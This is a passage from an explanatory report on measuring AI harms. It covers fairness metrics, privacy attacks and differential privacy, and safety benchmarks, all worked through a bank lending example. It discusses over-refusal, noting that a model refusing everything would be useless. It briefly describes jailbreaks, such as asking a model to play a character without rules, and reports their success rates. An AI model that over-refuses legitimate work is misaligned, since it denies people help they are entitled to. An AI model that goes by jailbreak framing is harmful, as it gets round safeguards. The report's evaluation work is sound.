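The collection by Rismani and colleagues ends in 2023 and focuses on systems each built for one application, so its counts are more relevant to the bank's scoring model than to the bank's chat assistant. The 2024 review covers generative AI but also ends in 2023. The field moves fast, so neither source shows how many measures of each component exist in late 2026.

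More recent work suggests that the imbalance has lasted, though it doesn't give a new count by component. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17 about why AI safety and ethics research makes so little use of studies with people. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and recommends assessing whole systems, including how people behave when they use them.

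Even an up-to-date count would need careful interpretation, because some components need fewer measures than others. One good meter may be enough to measure how much electricity the bank's system uses. But the bank's final approval rates depend on the model, the assistant and the officers together, so the small number of full-system measures is more worrying for fairness than for energy.

A large number of measures can also leave much of a subject uncovered, since reusing a test can add to the count without covering another kind of bias. Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations of representational harm and toxic content, and just over a fifth tested associations between gender and occupation, such as whether a model links nurses with women. Few examined age, religion, disability or social class. Many researchers borrowed the idea from Winogender and WinoBias, which test whether software can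 identify whom a pronoun refers to. Developers then reused these tests to look for social bias in general, and OpenAI drew on the same approach for its image generator DALL-E 2.

Measures designed for other purposes can fill gaps too. The collection by Rismani and colleagues includes acceptance rates, which measure how often people follow an AI system's suggestions. The coders treated these as a sign of interpersonal harm, because people may come to rely on the system too much. The bank could calculate the same rate separately for groups A and B. In the earlier example, officers accepted 75% of the refusals in group A and 92% in group B. Comparing these rates would reveal an allocative hazard in the interaction. The bank would still have to check that the measure works for this new purpose, for instance by making sure that the refusals in both groups were equally justified.

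Rauh and colleagues argue that the number of evaluations can't establish whether a risk is well covered, but that if there are none, evaluators have no ready-made tool. This distinction is useful only if the search was broad enough to find such tools. Rismani and colleagues found no measures of socio-economic harm, but they searched only computing research and could easily have missed an economist's study of jobs. The collection by Rauh and colleagues does include studies of generative AI's economic impact. Since the Rismani result is evidence only about computing research, someone who needs a measure of socio-economic harm has reason to look in economics before creating one.

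The two collections can also differ in coverage because they have different inclusion criteria. The review of generative AI excluded evaluations that nobody had yet applied to a generative system. It therefore left out existing tests for harmful video that researchers might be able to adapt. Those tests still needed a trial on generated video, but that takes less work than developing a new test.

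### Published measures that go unused

The well-covered parts of the table may also contain fewer usable measures than they appear to. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose work included testing systems built on language models for representational harms. The participants knew of many public datasets, benchmarks and tools, but no more than two participants used any one of them.

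All 12 participants had rejected public instruments that did not fit their needs closely enough, and many had doubts about what the instruments measured. One had examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in software that detects hate speech, but many of the dataset's examples contained words about gender and had nothing to do with bias. Half of the participants were uncomfortable with public datasets and benchmarks under any circumstances, because a model might have been trained on the test and learned the answers.

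Other obstacles had little to do with quality. Some participants could not use a dataset because of its licence, or could not send customers' data to an outside tool. Others had no time to search for existing measures. One participant's company wanted a small set of perhaps 30 cases that must never fail, but it was unclear how to extract them from a large benchmark. The bank might have the same difficulty if it needed a short test for each update to its assistant.

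These interviews show what kinds of obstacles exist but not how common they are. Harvey and colleagues cold-emailed 73 potential participants but interviewed only one of them, and found the other interviewees by different means. They acknowledge that people who had struggled with public measures were probably more likely to take part. A measure that companies ignore can still be useful to a regulator or a university researcher.

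Many participants had built their own tests, often from company data. Such tests seldom appear in published collections, so the counts can miss measures companies use every day. For example, a company might measure the user-output interaction by recording how often people accept its assistant's suggestions, but never publish that measure. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the literature alone whether companies measure a component privately or not at all.

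## Measures of training data and of the model

The bank can measure its loan records before it trains a model. After training, it can also test whether the model has learned a stereotype or would reveal somebody's record. Some of these measures can be calculated in a spreadsheet, but others require training data that most developers keep private.

### Class imbalance

Suppose the bank's records cover 10,000 past applications, 8,000 from men and 2,000 from women. Class imbalance compares the sizes of the two groups. Amazon Web Services (AWS) includes it in Clarify, a tool for detecting bias, and AWS's *Class Imbalance (CI)* (2026) divides the difference between the two counts by their total:

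class imbalance = (8,000 − 2,000) ÷ (8,000 + 2,000) = 0.6

A score of 0 means the groups are equal in size, and 1 or −1 means one group is missing. A model trained mostly on men may make more mistakes about women because training rewards it for fitting the larger group. The model may also learn chance patterns in the smaller group's data that don't hold for that group in general.

It's hard to say whether 0.6 is too high. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Experience*, use four other indexes, which run from 0 (only one group) to 1 (groups of equal size). They take their thresholds from earlier studies of when imbalance led to unfair results.

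| Index | Score for the bank's records | Unbalanced if below |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Shannon | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Simpson | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Inverse imbalance ratio | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The records pass all four, and would keep passing until the number of women fell to about 1,330 in 10,000. With two groups, every index depends only on the women's share, so the four results are not independent evidence.

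That is also the main weakness of class imbalance. A bank with records for 800,000 men and 200,000 women would also score 0.6, although 200,000 records may be plenty. The smaller bank could reach a perfect score of 0 by deleting the records of 6,000 men, but its model would have no more data about women to learn from. The score would also stay the same if half of the women's records were missing income.

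### Label disparity

A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as whether the bank approved a loan. Label disparity measures the gap in outcomes between two groups, which class imbalance does not. AWS's *Difference in Proportions of Labels (DPL)* defines it as the share of one group with the good outcome minus the share of the other. If officers approved 5,600 of the men (70%) and 1,100 of the women (55%), the disparity is 0.15. The hazard is that the model will copy the gap, since training pushes it to reproduce past decisions.

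A gap in the totals can disappear when the records are split up. Here are the same approvals by size of loan:

| | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 4,800 of 6,000 (80%) | 600 of 750 (80%) |
| Large loans | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 500 of 1,250 (40%) |
| All loans | 5,600 of 8,000 (70%) | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) |

Officers treated men and women alike within each size of loan, but they refused women more often overall because women more often asked for large loans, which officers usually refused. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a difference between groups disappears or reverses once the data are split into subgroups. Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, give the example of admissions at Berkeley, where women applied more often to departments with low acceptance rates.

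Clarify has a conditional measure for such cases. For each loan size, it subtracts women's share of approvals from their share of refusals, then averages the results, giving more weight to sizes with more applications. Women made up 11.1% of both refusals and approvals for small loans, and 38.5% of both for large loans, so the conditional disparity is 0.

This zero does not prove that the bank treated women fairly. Its staff may have steered women towards large loans, and a comparison within each loan size would hide that. The person running the test chooses which attribute to control for, and the formula can't be used to distinguish an attribute that fairly explains a difference from one through which discrimination happened.

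The choice of label also matters. Past approvals reflect loan officers' decisions, including any prejudice in them. Repayment is closer to what the bank wants to predict, but the bank only has repayment data for people who got a loan.

### k-anonymity

Removing names from a dataset does not make it anonymous. Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 20 dollars and compared it with supposedly anonymous medical data on state employees. Six voters had Governor William Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his postcode, so she could identify his medical records. Sweeney (2002) estimates in *k-Anonymity* that postcode, gender and date of birth were probably enough to single out 87% of Americans.

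She calls such a combination a quasi-identifier. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of these values in it appears at least k times. To get there, the data holder usually makes values vaguer, for example by replacing ages with ranges. Suppose the bank wants to share these records of missed payments with a university:

| Age | Postcode begins | Sex | Reason for missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
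| 30–39 | 021 | F | Illness |
| 30–39 | 021 | F | Illness |
| 30–39 | 021 | F | Illness |
| 40–49 | 021 | M | Job loss |
| 40–49 | 021 | M | Divorce |
| 40–49 | 021 | M | Illness |

Each combination of age, postcode and sex appears three times, so k is 3. The hazard is that someone could identify a person in the data, which a higher k should make harder. But anyone who knows that their 34-year-old neighbour is in this table learns that she was ill, without working out which row is hers. *Disclosure Risk from Homogeneity Attack in Differentially Private Frequency Distribution* (2021) describes this attack and one response to it, ℓ-diversity, which requires each matching set of rows to contain at least ℓ different sensitive values. In this table, the men's rows contain three different values, but the women's rows all contain the same one.

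Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, used LinkedIn profiles to identify three online students in data that Harvard and MIT had released through their platform edX, and found that thousands more might be vulnerable. Experts had prepared the data with a k of 5 to comply with US law on student privacy, so the attack tested the argument, made by defenders of k-anonymity, that it works when experts apply it properly.

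Cohen also proves that k-anonymity can fail even if the data holder treats every column as a quasi-identifier. The proof covers methods that make values vaguer in fixed steps and hide no more than they have to. If such a method hides the ages in two otherwise identical rows, an attacker can infer that the ages differ, because the method would have left matching ages visible. Cohen did not test this attack on real anonymisation software and knew of no package that guarantees to hide as little as the proof assumes. Combining two k-anonymous releases can also defeat the protection, so k is a poor guide to the risk from a dataset that its owner updates every year.

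### Audits of web-scale text

All of these measures require a table with a column for each attribute. The text that trains a language model has no column for sex or age, and there is far too much of it for people to read. Google trained its small model VaultGemma on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Auditors measure what software can find in raw text. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) indexed the whole training set of OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. The index shows how much of a passage appears in the training set, counted in runs of 13 tokens. A passage of 112 tokens contains 100 such runs, so if 15 of them are in the index, the overlap is 15%. The paper also compared texts by date, vocabulary and, for some sources, a quality score.

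A high overlap is good evidence that the training set contains a passage, such as a customer's complaint that includes her address. Overlap measures miss paraphrases and can't be used to tell whether the passages about a community are demeaning.

Another kind of audit examines a dataset's documentation. Rondina and colleagues use a checklist with questions about how people collected, processed and maintained the dataset, and score each item 1 if the documentation has the information and 0 if it does not. A dataset with a bad collection method can still get full marks if it is fully documented.

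Outsiders can't take any of these measurements if the developer doesn't disclose the data. Shi and colleagues needed a model with open data for every stage of training, and only OLMo 2 and its successor OLMo 3 qualified among the open models they considered. The bank can't search its assistant's training data for mentions of its customers, count how often a passage was repeated or check which communities the text describes, so it can only look for traces of the data in the model.

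### Embedding association tests

Stereotypes can leave such traces in embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the word embedding association test in 2017. The tester supplies two sets of names and two sets of describing words, here P for words like "reliable" and N for words like "unreliable". Each name w gets a score:

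s(w) = average cos(w, p) over P − average cos(w, n) over N

The cosine, cos, is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A positive score means that the name is closer to "reliable". The test then compares the groups:

effect size = (average s for group A's names − average s for group B's names) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the names

Suppose two names from group A score 0.10 and 0.06, and two from group B score 0.02 and −0.02. The group averages are 0.08 and 0, the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.052, and the effect size is 1.55. Researchers would usually call that large, although the gap in cosines is only 0.08. The effect size reflects how cleanly the scores separate the two groups, which can be high even when the association is weak.

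The test also measures how often a random division of the names would produce a gap as big. Real tests need longer lists, because four names can form two pairs in only six ways, so even the most extreme result has a one in six probability of arising by chance.

The hazard is that the model has learned a stereotype and will reinforce it. However, the score depends heavily on which words the tester chooses. Current language models also give a word a different embedding in each sentence, so the tester has to choose the sentences and which layer of the model to examine. Even a robust score does not establish that the assistant will write biased explanations.

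### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether someone can tell that a particular record was in the training data. This matters when being in the data reveals something about a person. If the bank trained a model only on customers in arrears, anyone who could confirm that the nurse's record was in the training data would learn that she had fallen behind on her payments.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the test as a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training data or one from the general population. The attacker can query the model and has to guess where the record came from. The score, called the membership advantage, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If the attacker correctly labels 620 of 1,000 training records as members and wrongly labels 450 of 1,000 others:

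membership advantage = 0.62 − 0.45 = 0.17

Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. A simple attack labels a record a "member" whenever the model's error on it is unusually small. This works well on models that overfit, meaning they do much better on their training data than on new data. But Yeom and colleagues also built models that revealed which records they were trained on without overfitting much, so a bank can't rule out the problem by checking accuracy on new applicants.

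An average can hide serious exposure. An attacker who was certain about ten of the 1,000 members and knew nothing about the rest would have an advantage of only 0.01.

Shi and colleagues ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models and scored each by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the best attacks averaged 0.68. One of the best, which was also among the simplest, compares how predictable a text is to the model with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other kinds of data.

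Many earlier benchmarks gave misleading scores because their members and non-members differed in other ways. Some took members from old Wikipedia pages and non-members from new ones, so an attack could succeed by detecting the date. Shi and colleagues matched the two sets so closely that a classifier given only the text, without access to the model, scored 0.50. When they deliberately mismatched the sets, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42. Building matched sets requires knowing what is in the training data, so an outsider who attacks a closed model can't easily tell a real success from a false one.

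A low score does not prove safety either, because the score depends on the attack. Stronger attacks train "reference" models to estimate how predictable a text would be to a model that was not trained on it, which takes a lot of computation for large models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that such attacks can work on pre-trained language models, but their overall success is limited.

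### Memorisation

Memorisation tests check for a more direct leak, in which the model reproduces its training text. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google (2025) used a standard version of this test. They took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the 50 tokens that came next in the sample. They counted a perfect match as exact memorisation and a match with up to 10% edits as approximate memorisation.

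The team found no memorisation in VaultGemma, which it had trained with differential privacy. It found memorisation in every earlier Gemma model, though less in the newer ones.

If the million samples were random, zero matches would still be compatible with a true rate of about three in a million, which in 13 trillion tokens would be several hundred thousand passages of 100 tokens. The test also detects memorised text only if the model continues it when given its actual opening words, and it counts a memorised software licence the same as a memorised medical letter.

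### Differential privacy

Attacks can show that a model leaks, but a failed attack can't show that it doesn't. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Charest and Drechsler (2026), in *Differential Privacy and its Application to Survey Data*, give the definition. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a way of training a model, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set A of possible results:

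P[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ

Including one person's record can make the probability of any result at most e^ε (epsilon) times what it would be without that record, plus a small allowance δ (delta). If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, a result with a 10% chance without the nurse's record has at most about an 11% chance with it. Training usually achieves this by limiting how far each example can move the model at each step and then adding random noise.

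Epsilon also limits membership inference. Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage can't exceed e^ε − 1, which says nothing once ε is above 0.69, because no advantage can exceed 1 anyway. A tighter limit follows from two inequalities in *UniAud* (2025), where α and β are the attacker's two error rates:

α + e^ε β ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε α + β ≥ 1 − δ

Adding them and ignoring δ gives α + β ≥ 2 ÷ (1 + e^ε). The advantage is 1 − α − β, so it is at most (e^ε − 1) ÷ (e^ε + 1).

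| ε | e^ε | Limit from Yeom and colleagues | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2.72 | None | 0.46 |
| 2 | 7.39 | None | 0.76 |
| 8 | 2,981 | None | 0.999 |

VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2. An attacker could correctly identify 88% of the training data's members while wrongly flagging 12% of non-members, and the guarantee would still hold. Real attacks will probably be much less accurate, but the guarantee is weaker than "provably private" suggests. Charest and Drechsler report little consensus on what value of ε is acceptable.

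The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count as separate records. Some documents could appear up to seven times. Under the standard rule, seven copies multiply ε by seven, from 2 to 14. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, such a document has almost no formal protection. The guarantee is also weak for a person who appears in many different documents.

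Protecting privacy reduces a model's performance. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, while an ordinary Gemma model of the same size answered 40%. Rismani and colleagues therefore link ε and δ to two opposite hazards: protection too weak to work, and protection so strong that it makes the data useless.

### A guarantee without a component

Differential privacy does not fit neatly into the five components. Charest and Drechsler stress that it is a property of an algorithm and not of any particular output. If the bank trained two models on the same records, one with noise and one without, and they happened to come out identical, only the one trained with noise would have a guarantee. Nobody could find ε by inspecting the model or the data, because both are the same in the two cases.

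A coder using Rismani and colleagues' list could justify labeling the guarantee "data/input", because it protects the people in the records, or "model", because it governs how the model was made. It would be reasonable to record both and note that the measure describes the training procedure. Without that note, a reader might think someone had tested a dataset or a model, when they had only proved a theorem about how the bank intended to train the model.

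The distinction matters in practice because the software may not follow the theorem. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that errors in proofs and code have made some published guarantees wrong. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists common pitfalls in implementing the mathematics.

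Auditors test a differential privacy guarantee by attacking the model. They often plant unusual records in the training data, train the model and test whether they can detect that those records were used. If an attack has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%, then ε must be at least ln(0.60 ÷ 0.10), or 1.79, apart from sampling error. If a bank had claimed an ε of 1, this result would contradict the claim and indicate a bug. If the audit had given a lower bound of only 0.5, the claim could be true or false, because a better attack might raise the bound.

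Proofs give an upper limit on ε, and audits give a lower limit. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), audits of DP-SGD, the most common private training method, can come within 30% of the proved value under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker. The proved value therefore often does not overstate ε by much, at least for the unusual records that auditors insert into the training data.

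### Early warnings and causes

Measures of data are most useful as early warnings. AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics* recommends calculating them before spending money on training, and they apply to whatever kind of model the bank later chooses. A class imbalance of 0.6 is a reason to check the model's error rate for women separately.

Comparing measures from two components can also help locate a cause. AWS's *Difference in Positive Proportions in Predicted Labels (DPPL)* compares the gap in the labels with the gap in the model's predictions. If the bank's records have a gap of 0.15 and the model recommends 72% of the men and 50% of the women in them, training has widened the gap to 0.22, so correcting the old labels would not be enough. A smaller gap after training would be less conclusive, because the model could still be less accurate for women.

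These numbers don't measure how the bank uses the model. A label gap of 0.15 is alarming in a system that decides on loans, but might not matter in one that predicts when customers will visit a branch. The numbers also cover only the groups that somebody thought to compare, so a good score for women as a whole could hide a bad one for older women in group B.

The privacy measures have a narrower gap. They protect the people whose records the bank trained on, but the bank's decisions affect new applicants. A differentially private model can still learn that borrowers with short credit histories often default, because that pattern does not depend on any one record. The bank can then use the model to refuse the nurse, even if she was never in the training data.

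## Measures of outputs, and what counts as an unacceptable value

Outputs are often the only part of an AI system that outsiders can test. Researchers measure the rate of favourable decisions, mistakes, offensive sentences or refusals. Someone then has to decide which rates are unacceptable, but most published measures include no guidance on this.

### Approvals and mistakes

In the bank's bad month, the model recommended 60% of group A's applicants and 42% of group B's. The disparate impact ratio was therefore 0.70, which fails the 80% (four-fifths) rule.

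The rule gives odd results when approvals are very common or very rare:

| Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio | 80% rule | Refusals, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80% | 0.82 | Pass | 2% and 20% |
| 60% | 42% | 0.70 | Fail | 40% and 58% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 0.70 | Fail | 95% and 96.5% |

The lender in the top row passes although it refuses group B ten times as often as group A, while the lender in the bottom row fails over a gap of 1.5 percentage points. A lender could reasonably report refusal rates as well, since people experience the refusals.

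One month's ratio also depends partly on chance. With 400 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, the usual 95% interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.58 to 0.84. The whole interval is below 1, so the model almost certainly recommends group A more often. But the interval includes 0.80, so it is less certain that the model would fail the 80% rule over a longer period.

The ratio also ignores whether the recommendations were right. Treatment equality, which Rismani and colleagues list among the measures of allocative harm, compares two kinds of mistake. For each group, it divides the number of false negatives (here, people the model rejected who would have repaid) by the number of false positives (people it recommended who then defaulted). Suppose the bank somehow knew how all 600 applicants would have behaved:

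| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, but would have repaid | 40 | 36 |
| Recommended, but would have defaulted | 20 | 6 |
| False negatives ÷ false positives | 2 | 6 |

In group B, the model rejects six reliable borrowers for every bad loan it recommends, compared with two in group A. It seems to be stricter with group B than the applicants' behaviour justifies.

Equal ratios would not prove that the model treats the groups equally. If group B had 40 false negatives and 20 false positives, both groups would have a ratio of 2. But group B has half as many applicants, so its applicants would be twice as likely as the other group's to be wrongly rejected or wrongly accepted.

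The bank doesn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of them, but some would default. The disparate impact ratio requires only the model's recommendations, which probably helps explain why it is so popular.

### Offensive text, refusals and attacks

The bank's assistant produces text, so testing it requires different measures. The HONEST score is the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. If testers gave the assistant 50 unfinished sentences about different groups of applicants, collected 20 completions of each, and found offensive content in 43 of the 1,000, the score would be 0.043.

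The HONEST score depends on which sentences the testers choose and what they count as offensive. It gives a mild insult the same weight as a vicious slur. A test that looks for offensive words would also miss a sentence like "Applicants from this district rarely keep their promises", which contains none and could do more damage in a loan decision than a swear word. Rismani and colleagues add that HONEST measures something users can see but does not measure what they experience.

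Tests of chatbots more often measure what a model does when asked for something harmful. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is how often attempts to make the model misbehave succeed. Many of these attempts use a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's safeguards, for example by asking it to play a character who has no rules.

One test in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, puts harmful requests into jailbreaks that people had already used. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, had an attack success rate of about 0.6% on requests to violate copyright. A rate this low can still be unsafe because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of success, somebody who made 100 attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

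The rate also applies only to the attacks tested. Developers can train a model to resist well-known jailbreaks, and its score will then improve even if a new jailbreak would still work.

A high refusal rate is good only if the requests deserve refusal. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score but be useless to the bank's loan officers. Testers therefore also need requests that sound dangerous but are legitimate, such as an officer's question about how to recognise a forged payslip. Refusal is also a poor response to some worrying messages. Someone who writes about hurting themselves needs a careful answer, and a flat refusal could leave them worse off.

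### Most measures have no criterion

Only 213 (26.9%) of the 791 measures that Rismani and colleagues collected came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Few of the papers that stated a criterion discussed what threshold would be appropriate.

Nobody can declare an HONEST score of 0.043 a hazard until someone sets bounds for acceptable scores. Rismani and colleagues accept that not every measure needs a predefined criterion, and a score without one can still be useful. If the previous version of the assistant scored 0.020, the bank knows that the new one is worse on this test. But the bank can't use the comparison to decide whether to withdraw the assistant, because both versions might be acceptable, or neither might be.

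Most of the stated criteria were for fairness, and these typically required parity, meaning equal results for different groups or similar individuals. Since exact parity is rarely feasible, the bank needs to know how large a gap it can tolerate. The criteria for transparency were vaguer, such as that good explanations should be "sparse" or "stable". If an assistant gives three reasons for a refusal, judges might disagree about whether the explanation is sparse.

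The right threshold for a measure depends on who uses it and for what, which the researchers who invent it usually don't know. A score of 0.043 on HONEST might be tolerable in a tool that drafts dialogue for crime novels, where some characters are meant to be unpleasant. The same score would be alarming in an assistant that describes loan applicants to the person deciding their case. A paper could still give later users a starting point by describing what happened at different values in one real setting.

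The legal context can also change while a system stays the same. The 80% rule comes from hiring guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The law firm NT Lakis (2026) reports that a Justice Department opinion in June 2026 found the guidelines' approach to disparate impact inconsistent with the main federal law on job discrimination. Federal hiring regulations dropped their references to the guidelines the next month. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which helped write the guidelines, has submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw them. The National Law Review reports that the official schedule projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

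The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made a similar change for lending when it removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not agree with the bureau's reading of the law. If the bank were American, the legal consequences of its 0.70 ratio might have changed on that date, but the ratio would have stayed the same and the nurse would still have lost her flat. A legal threshold alone therefore can't determine what counts as a hazard.

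### What 210 safety benchmarks test

Benchmarks for language models have similar problems with interpretation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the review of 210 benchmarks, sorts them using the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management grid that classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example of a test |
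|---|---|---|
| People are aware of it and understand it | 170 (81%) | A fixed set of known jailbreaks |
| People are aware of it but don't fully understand it | 33 (16%) | An automated search for new jailbreaks |
| Researchers understand it but safety testers overlook it | 5 (2%) | Performance on data unlike the training data |
| Nobody has anticipated it | 2 (1%) | Open-ended trials that reveal groups of AI agents copying one another |

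Testing mostly for known risks is more defensible than the 81% figure may suggest, because known risks include most of those that have already hurt people, and a fixed test lets evaluators compare two models fairly. A benchmark for an unknown risk is also nearly a contradiction, since anyone who writes a test for a risk already knows about it. The review recommends open-ended searches for new failures, which seems right, but these will probably always be a small share of benchmarks.

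Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) specify which risks they leave out, which is a more avoidable fault. A buyer who sees a good score on a jailbreak test may not realise that every attack in the test was a single message. Most of the benchmarks (68%) use isolated, single-turn exchanges, which also makes them a poor guide to AI agents that work through many steps.

The review found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) use the proportion of passes and failures as their main or only result. This measure doesn't account for the severity of each failure. A model that fails five tests in 100 would score 95% whether it failed by telling rude jokes or by giving workable instructions for making a poison.

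Researchers also often describe the proportion of failures as the probability that a model will behave unsafely. It could be a fair estimate of that probability if the test prompts were a random sample of what users will ask, but testers usually choose prompts to provoke failures. Even as an estimate for prompts of the same kind, a failure rate from a small test is very uncertain. Two failures in 90 prompts is a rate of 2.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 7.7%. Almost all the benchmarks (94%) acknowledge some uncertainty, but mostly in disclaimers.

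Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those have a principled basis for the levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a company's usage policy. The other 22 use the researchers' judgement or a language model's labels, or have no stated basis.

An unexplained scale is hard to use even if its order is sensible. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model with one failure at level 5 and four at level 1 has a lower average than a model with five failures at level 2. Whether the first model is safer depends on how much worse a 5 is than a 2, which the scale doesn't specify. The review recommends learning from fields that have worked on this for longer, such as trauma medicine, which has a standard scale for injuries.

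The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. The main pattern would hold even if many benchmarks were recoded. If half of the 166 benchmarks coded as pass/fail were misclassified, about 40% of all the benchmarks would still use pass/fail scores.

### Adjusting for how often people ask

To make refusal rates more informative, the review proposes multiplying a model's failure rate by how common each kind of request is in real use:

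adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

It takes refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. For sexual content, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of the test requests, and such requests make up 5.93% of WildChat:

(1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 = 0.194 × 0.0593 = 0.0115

That is about 11,500 answered requests for sexual content in every million. Claude 3 Haiku dates from 2024, so these figures illustrate the method rather than describe current models.

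| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Adjusted frequency | Per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 70 |
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 10 |

These figures follow the review's appendix. The review's main table swaps the refusal rates and adjusted frequencies for sexual content and violence, so the two adjusted frequencies don't match the formula. Applying the formula to the misprinted rows gives 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content, but the table shows 0.0115 and 0.0012. The review's main text also gives violence the adjusted frequency that belongs to sexual content.

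The model failed about nine times as often on sexual content as on self-harm, and people in WildChat asked for sexual content about 119 times as often. The adjusted frequencies therefore differ by a factor of about 1,000.

Adjusting for prevalence can change which model looks safer across several categories, although the review says it preserves the ranking of models, which is true within a single category. Claude 3 Opus refused 84% of all AIR 2024 requests, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models from Meta refused 71%. Opus also refused more often in three of the four categories in the table. But the Llama model refused more requests for sexual content, which makes up most of the adjusted total. The four adjusted frequencies add up to 0.020 for Opus and 0.014 for the Llama model, so the Llama model looks safer after the adjustment.

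The formula assumes that users' requests are about as hard to refuse as the test requests in the same category. It also assumes that WildChat's users resemble the people who will use the system. Loan officers probably ask the bank's assistant for sexual content in fewer than 6% of their messages, so the bank would have to estimate prevalence from its own logs. This is a disadvantage for a developer who wants one score for every customer, but it is probably unavoidable because customers' risks differ.

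### Severity and likelihood

In safety engineering, risk depends on how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. Prevalence helps only with likelihood. It can stand in for risk when the failures are about equally serious, as they might be when comparing two versions of a model within one narrow category, but it is a poor substitute across the categories in the table. Some of the requests for sexual content probably came from adults writing fiction that harmed nobody, while a bad answer about self-harm can contribute to a death.

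According to the table, the two categories would carry roughly equal risk if an answered request about self-harm did about 1,000 times as much damage on average as one for sexual content. Above that multiple, self-harm would be the more serious problem despite being so rare. People will disagree about the right multiple, but choosing one openly is better than leaving severity out, which amounts to setting the multiple at 1.

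Severity also varies within a category. Sexual content includes both erotic fiction and fake nude images of real children, like those in Almendralejo. Harm also does not always grow in proportion to the number of failures. According to the review, twice as many failures on extremism might cause far more than twice the damage, because extremist material can spread.

The review includes an example that measures severity in money. It estimates what a platform with about 1,000 daily users and 3.65 million requests a year might owe for copyright violations. About 1% of requests in WildChat are jailbreaks, and the review uses GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate of 0.6%. It estimates that about 0.2% of alleged infringements reach court, by comparing federal lawsuits with takedown notices, and that a typical award is $31,591:

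3,650,000 × 0.01 × 0.006 × 0.002 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000 a year

The review rounds each factor to an order of magnitude and gets about $10,000. The 1% is a placeholder, because nobody knows how many jailbreaks concern copyright.

The bigger problem is using the typical award to calculate an expected loss, which requires the ordinary average. The typical award of $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of very large awards, and some awards in the data reach millions of dollars. If awards follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on the logarithmic scale) with the spread that the review reports, the ordinary average is about $406,000 and the expected loss is about $178,000 a year. This is 13 times the first estimate, although the model's failure rate is the same. When a few cases are far worse than the rest, they can account for most of the risk, so a severity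 figure based on typical cases will be too low.

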